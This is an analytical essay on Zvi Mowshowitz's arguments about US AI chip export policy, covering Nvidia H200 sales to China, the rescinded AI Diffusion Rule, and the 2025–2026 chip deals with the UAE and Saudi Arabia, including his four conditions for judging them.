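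The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, another think tank, supported the sales in *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025). It argued that they would take money from Nvidia's Chinese competitors, pay for research into the next generation of chips and keep China's leading AI companies reliant on American technology. Mowshowitz rejected the last point for the same reasons as before. If it was too late to stop the sales, he wanted Washington to limit their quantity and refuse to allow sales of newer chips.

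BIS limited these sales when it opened them to case-by-case review on 15 January 2026. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the new policy covers chips with a total processing power (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. For each product, the combined TPP a seller ships to China may not exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers, so a company that had supplied a million H200s in the United States could send 500,000 to China.

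The exporter must also certify that the sale will not delay American orders or use factory capacity that would have gone to them. An independent American laboratory has to test the chips, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses them remotely. These conditions nominally address Mowshowitz's objection that every chip for China is one taken from America, but not his other objection, that China would have the chips.

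Brookings later found that no Chinese company had bought an H200 by mid-May 2026, because the Chinese government objected. Chinese commentators had been arguing over whether to buy the chips to speed up AI development or hold out for technological independence, as the title of Wang and Delach's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* suggests. In July, Trivium China's *Beijing rations Nvidia H200 chips to its top AI firms* (2026) relayed a report that Beijing would let its largest AI companies import fewer than 200,000 H200s, which they could use only for training, and would require them to run finished models on Chinese processors.

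Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter it reported that November, but had stopped shipping them by then, according to Betz's *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026). AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) says the halt put the whole licensing arrangement in doubt.

Mowshowitz had not expected Beijing to keep refusing Nvidia's chips. In August 2025 he wrote that China's leaders would have to "absolutely lose their minds" to turn down H20s, but they went on to refuse a far better chip for months. Their refusal also counts against Lutnick and Huang, who hoped China would come to depend on Nvidia. Beijing is guarding against that dependence by reserving Nvidia chips for training and using Chinese processors for other work. By April 2026 Mowshowitz had made this part of his argument, predicting that Beijing would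 block Nvidia whenever its sales threatened Huawei, leaving only sales that America should not want to make.

### China's chips and models

Huang told Dwarkesh Patel that China already had plenty of chips. He said Huawei had just had a record year and shipped millions of chips, and that fully powered data centres were sitting empty. Mowshowitz asked why the data centres were empty if chips were so plentiful, and accepted Patel's figure that China had about a tenth of America's compute.

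The available evidence on Chinese factories mostly supports him. Asia Society cites estimates that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, spends 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC to make 5-nanometre-class chips. The share of its chips that work is reportedly about a third of TSMC's. Factories making AI chips in China are also short of other components.

Mowshowitz's prediction about models has held up less well. In May 2025 he expected that DeepSeek would find it very difficult to keep pace as training became more expensive. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026) listed a report that DeepSeek's V4 performed comparably to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on many tasks, cost hundreds of times less and used Chinese chips for inference. Comparable performance on many tasks doesn't show that V4 matches GPT-5.5 on the hardest ones, and Mowshowitz had always said that following is easier than leading.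 Even so, having less compute had not set DeepSeek back as much as he predicted.

By July 2026 some American developers were worried about their lead. Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had warned Washington about China's open models and accused Chinese rivals of copying their models' capabilities. Huang, by contrast, saw "zero possibility" that China would drive American companies out of business. If the accusation is right, a lead in compute is worth less than Mowshowitz supposed, because competitors can copy some of the capabilities it produces.

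### Arguing from a race he did not want

Mowshowitz wrote the May post for people whose first aim was to beat China, though he said at the start that he disagreed with putting that ahead of human survival. His main fear was that people would build superintelligence before they knew how to control it, in which case it would not matter which country built it first. He argued that withdrawing the rule was a mistake even for someone who did not share this fear, and that a government set on winning the race should at least try to win it.

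Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, found this bizarre. In a comment on the post, he called it an example of "jumping down the slippery slope", in which people who see a bad outcome as inevitable become almost offended when others don't hurry towards it. He compared Mowshowitz to the engineer in an old joke who lies under a jammed guillotine and tells the executioners how to fix it. Ngo asked whether urging America to race properly was the opposite of what would encourage international cooperation on AI.

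A commenter called orthonormal defended the tactic, arguing that Mowshowitz wanted export rules and was addressing people who opposed them but wanted America to build superintelligence first. It was useful to show these people that their goal required the rules, even if Mowshowitz did not share that goal. According to orthonormal, Mowshowitz's real view, that nobody should build superintelligence soon, led to the same policy.

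That is a little too simple, because Mowshowitz wrote in the same post that he strongly wanted America to lead in AGI and then in superintelligence. He disagreed with his readers more about how much priority to give the race than about wanting to be ahead. Orthonormal also didn't answer Ngo's practical worry that readers persuaded by the post may become keener on racing as well as on export rules. Mowshowitz seems to have accepted that risk because the two causes overlapped. When the administration announced in July 2025 that it would allow H20 sales again, he wrote that he had been able to work with a government that ignored his main concerns in the name of national security, but that it was now giving up national security too. In 2026 he added a note that he was not calling for a race.

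Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, welcomed anything that slowed American AI companies, including self-inflicted harm such as a failure to build nuclear power stations, because it left more time before AGI. He thought even selling chips abroad might help, since the buyers would use them less well or would not be trying to build AGI at all. His argument accepts Mowshowitz's claim that exports leave American companies with fewer chips, but treats this as a benefit. It also assumes that Chinese developers would be content to follow, however many chips they had. Ruthenis took more seriously the counterargument that a future ban on AGI research would be easier to enforce if the chips stayed in Western hands, but said he would still give that up for a few more years.

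## What did he want in place of the rule?

Mowshowitz never drafted a replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule. A week after the withdrawal, he came closest to describing one in *America Makes AI Chip Diffusion Deal with UAE and KSA* (May 2025), a post on the deals with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. "It's not about a particular set of rules," he wrote. He wanted to keep advanced chips out of Chinese hands and stop Chinese users from reaching them over a network, and he said he would happily accept a better way to achieve that.

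He judged critics of the rule by what they wanted instead. Some wanted different controls that would still keep large numbers of chips from China, and he was willing to discuss those. Others argued that America should protect its lead in compute by selling the compute, and he disagreed with them "in the strongest possible terms". He put Thompson and Huang in the second group. Smith of Microsoft, who wanted secure data centres without caps, would belong in the first.

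Mowshowitz thought Sacks failed the test over Malaysia. When Malaysia announced an AI system running on Huawei chips, Sacks said the administration had rescinded the rule "just in time". Mowshowitz replied in *AI #117* that the plan involved only 3,000 chips and that about $14 million of American chips could replace them. Malaysia had bought over $1 billion of American AI chips in each of the previous two months. The Malaysian official who had mentioned Huawei soon retracted her remarks.

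The test concerns only China, so it does not show how much compute a third country should have. That question was a large part of his concern about the Gulf deals.

### The size of the Gulf deals

The agreement with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) included a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Lennart Heim, a compute researcher, estimated that it could support up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, the generation after the H100, at 2 kilowatts per chip including cooling and other equipment. He said the campus was bigger than any other major AI infrastructure project announced so far. Bloomberg reported that American companies would get 80 per cent of the chips sent to the UAE, and G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, would get 20 per cent. In Saudi Arabia, the AI company Humain was to get several hundred thousand of Nvidia's most advanced processors.

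A B200 performs about 2,250 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, so its TPP is 2,250 × 16 = 36,000. The full campus would therefore hold

2,500,000 × 36,000 = 90 billion TPP,

or about 114 times the rule's country cap of 790 million.

| Quantity | Million TPP | Approximate number of B200s |
|---|---|---|
| Country cap, 2025–27 | 790 | 22,000 |
| Country cap with full increase for assurances | 1,580 | 44,000 |
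| One national VEU in one country, 2027 | 5,064 | 140,000 |
| G42's reported 20 per cent | 18,000 | 500,000 |
| Whole campus | 90,000 | 2,500,000 |

Comparing the deal with the cap exaggerates the change, since companies with VEU status did not count against the cap and the campus would take years to fill. But even through those companies, the rule would have allowed far less than the deal did. G42's share alone was about three and a half times what one national VEU could have held in the UAE in 2027. American companies could have placed the other 2 million B200s there under the 7 per cent limit only if they had the equivalent of nearly 29 million worldwide. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* likewise concluded that G42 would get vastly more computing power than the rule permitted.

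Mowshowitz was sceptical about what America would get in return. The UAE had promised about $200 billion of deals, including aluminium, petroleum and aircraft, and its president spoke of investing $1.4 trillion over ten years. The country's existing direct investment in the United States was $38 billion. Mowshowitz thought the important term was the requirement that the UAE do most of its data centre spending in America.

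### Can an auditor count the racks?

The deals' security terms were not public, and Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* suggested that the administration might not have settled some crucial details. Mowshowitz so had to judge the deals partly by officials' statements about security, which alarmed him.

Sacks talked only about physical diversion, in which somebody ships the chips on to China, and not about remote access, in which Chinese companies rent chips that stay where they are. He thought diversion was easy to prevent. He said that AI supercomputers were eight feet tall and weighed two tons, unlike diamonds in a briefcase, and that an auditor could "just visit the data center and count server racks".

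Mowshowitz was terrified that people were praising this statement. A rack is heavy, but the valuable parts slide out, and someone could replace them with dummies without changing the count. He also thought remote access was a much more likely problem, which counting racks doesn't address, because the chips stay where they should be. He presumed that the officials doing the actual work had better precautions in mind. Schneider doubted that they had the staff, recalling that Kevin Wolf, a former senior export-control official, told him in 2022 that the Commerce Department had only two people in China to inspect sites.

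Sacks was right that size makes theft harder. Tenants would probably notice if someone removed tens of thousands of chips from a working data centre, because they would lose computing power they were paying for. This protects the American companies' share of the chips better than the chips G42 runs for itself.

Mowshowitz put Sacks's statement to o3, the OpenAI model, without saying whose it was, and asked whether it was accurate. The model's answer was "mostly wrong". He then asked how many chips would be diverted from a G42 data centre if this were the whole security regime. The model gave a 90 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 50 per cent. G42 was to have a fifth of the chips, so if nobody diverted any of the other four-fifths, the loss would be

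0.2 × 5% = 1% to 0.2 × 50% = 10%

of all the chips in the UAE. On a full campus, that is between 25,000 and 250,000 B200s. Even the lower figure is more than the AI Diffusion Rule would have let the whole country buy under its cap.

These numbers deserve very little weight. The model had no data on G42's operations and no access to the agreement, and nobody had shown that its confidence intervals on such questions were reliable. It also estimated losses under a regime Mowshowitz did not expect the government to use. Its first answer got the law wrong on remote access, the subject he cared about most. It treated remote access by restricted users as an export-control violation, but BIS did not count it as an export. The calculation does show that a modest rate of loss from a very large site adds up to a lot of chips.

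Actual cases are better evidence, though they point to a different weakness, which is deception about who is buying the chips. In Singapore, prosecutors had charged three men with fraud for allegedly disguising the final customer for servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips, and Malaysian officials were investigating too. SemiAnalysis had already described traders re-exporting chips to China and Huawei using shell companies. These cases support Mowshowitz's worry about Malaysia more directly than they support a prediction that G42 would remove the chips from a closely watched campus.

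But G42's history gave reason for caution. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Notes from the UAE*, the company had held stakes in Chinese firms, including ByteDance. American intelligence agencies learned in 2022 that G42 had allegedly given Huawei technology that China's military later used to extend the range of air-to-air missiles.

### Money, ties and electricity

Dylan Patel and others at SemiAnalysis defended the deals. They thought America would gain Gulf money, closer ties between the region and American technology, and electricity for data centres. They also warned that the deals needed tight security, including for model weights. Mowshowitz thought these were the right things to discuss, but was less impressed by the benefits than they were.

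Mowshowitz asked whether American AI was short of money. The largest technology companies were already investing hundreds of billions of dollars a year and could borrow cheaply. If they could buy every available chip anyway, Gulf money would mostly change who owned the chips. He called this question a major crux, and accepted that the deals would look much better if SemiAnalysis was right that companies would have trouble financing their plans.

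He again doubted that buying American chips would tie anyone to the rest of American technology. He also questioned who would depend on whom, since the host countries could always cut off the power to the data centres, which would give them some leverage over America.

He accepted that the electricity was valuable. But 5 gigawatts is only about 1 per cent of what American power stations produce on average, and he saw no sign that Washington had tried everything at home. He wanted the government to treat power generation as a national emergency, with special zones for data centres and exemptions from permitting rules. Failing that, he would have preferred a closer ally to host the data centres. In his view, the Gulf deals were "at best" a second-best solution to a problem America had made for itself.

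The economist Tyler Cowen supported the deals more hesitantly. He agreed that American sites might be preferable, but thought local opposition would prevent anyone from building there fast enough, and that refusing the deals could let China reach superintelligence first. He supposed he would make the deals if he were president, but had little confidence in anyone's judgement on the matter, including his own. He also asked who would have final control of the data centres and whether the Gulf states would need nuclear weapons to guard them.

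Mowshowitz thought these were many of the right questions. He replied that America's shortage of electricity was a policy choice, and that China was held back by a lack of chips, which Gulf electricity and money would not fix. He saw little reason to give authoritarian governments so much influence to get electricity that America could generate itself.

### His four conditions

Mowshowitz ended by saying that such a deal would be justifiable, as a way of staying ahead of China and with America's other policies taken as given, if and only if all of these were true:

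1. Security is robust. The chips stay under American physical control, America decides what happens with the compute and keeps the leverage, and the Gulf states can be relied on as friends.
2. This was essentially the best deal America could have got.
3. The deal makes a major difference to how many advanced chips America or China can put to use. For most of the chips, either the big American companies would have run out of money or electricity, or China would have had surplus chips that it could not otherwise deploy.
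4. The partnerships are worth more diplomatically than they appeared to him from public information.

These conditions are much stricter than his test for critics. A deal could keep every chip away from China and still fail the third condition because American companies would have used the chips themselves. He was least sure of the fourth. In the original version of the post, he wrote that geopolitics was not his specialty and that if he was wrong, it was probably about the value or reliability of the Gulf states. A week of discussion had moved him slightly towards thinking them more important.

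### What the administration did next

In November 2025 the Commerce Department licensed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the family that includes the B200, and also approved sales to Humain. G42's allowance was more than the old country cap but only about 7 per cent of its reported share of the campus. The licences came with security conditions and limits on Chinese remote access, so they partly matched what Mowshowitz had asked for.

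The administration also drafted a rule that would have required permits for AI chip exports worldwide, but withdrew it in March 2026. For the time being, most countries had no general replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule. In *U.S. AI Statecraft*, the Georgetown research centre CSET called for formal oversight of the Saudi and Emirati deals and a coherent international framework for them. According to Mondaq, BIS clarified in May that its 2023 control on companies with Chinese parents still applied in third countries. That control restricts who can receive the chips but doesn't cover renting them.

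In July BIS removed most of the licensing requirements for the UAE. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) allows advanced chips to go without a licence to the Emirati government, G42 and its cloud company Core42, and eight American companies, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. The rule sets no limit on quantity and does not require the 80/20 split. The approvals for G42 and Core42 expire on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise, and if the two have not become American companies by then, they must apply to stay on the list.

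Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, pointed out that this ended the security conditions on earlier shipments. It also removed the limits on Chinese remote access, because they were part of the licences. Talal Al Kaissi, the chief executive of Core42, disputed such criticism and said the UAE's new status would strengthen AI security (Combs 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

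The November 2026 rule restored some protection, because its licence requirement for data centres that supply Chinese companies applies in every country. The July rule kept licence requirements based on a chip's end use, so G42's exemption should not override the November requirement. BIS also brought back licensing for most sales to Malaysia, the country Mowshowitz had singled out. As of December 2026, the controls deal directly with remote access, as he had wanted, but they depend on exporters knowing who the eventual customers will be.

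### Did the deals meet his conditions?

The security condition does not seem to be met for G42's share. G42 can hold the chips itself, and Leber and colleagues warn that Washington now has less visibility into what happens to them and less legal authority over it. American companies will presumably control their own data centres, but these are still exposed to the host government and to war. Iran has struck data centres in the region, so Cowen's question about guarding them seems less fanciful than it did in 2025.

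There is also little sign that America held out for the best available deal. Leber and colleagues found no new security commitments from the UAE in return for the July rule, and no visible concessions on its relations with China or Russia. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42, which would give Washington more oversight, and the April 2027 deadline gives Washington some leverage to enforce that promise. Schneider argued in 2025 that America could ask for much more, such as an off switch for its cloud companies, because China did not have enough chips to offer the Gulf an alternative. BIS values Emirati investment in the United States at over $1 trillion, which is hard to reconcile with the $38 billion Mowshowitz cited unless the larger figure includes pledges or other kinds of investment.

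The evidence since 2025 mostly supports Mowshowitz's doubts about the third condition. Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026) quotes Chris McGuire, who led work on chip controls in the Biden White House, as saying the July rule worsens a severe shortage and slows American AI development. TSMC had recently warned that the shortage had no immediate solution. With chips that scarce, American companies would probably have bought most of those going to the Gulf, though it is less certain that they could have powered them all at home. BIS says the exports will not compromise construction in America, but unlike its policy on H200 sales to China, the July rule does not require exporters to certify that American orders come first.

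The fourth condition has held up best. In the July rule, BIS credited the UAE with a key role in Operation Epic Fury, the American military campaign against Iran. Freifeld (2026) reported in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that the country was increasingly important to Washington's strategy there. Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026) noted that the UAE now has a status that neither Israel nor Saudi Arabia has. Mowshowitz had suspected that he might be underestimating the Gulf states in this way. But their value as military partners does not guarantee that they will side with America on AI. Abu Dhabi's investment fund MGX has put more money into a French data centre, which Leber and colleagues read as an effort to keep its options open.

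Since Mowshowitz required all four conditions, the deals as they stand do not seem to meet his standard. He does not appear to have judged them himself since the terms became public. In the week of the announcement, he wrote in *AI #117* that the deals could be "anything from reasonable to civilizational suicide", depending on security and how the governments carried them out. In a later interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Zvi Mowshowitz on Longer Timelines, RL-induced Doom*, he gave chip exports as one reason he had become more worried about AI, but he was referring to exports to China.
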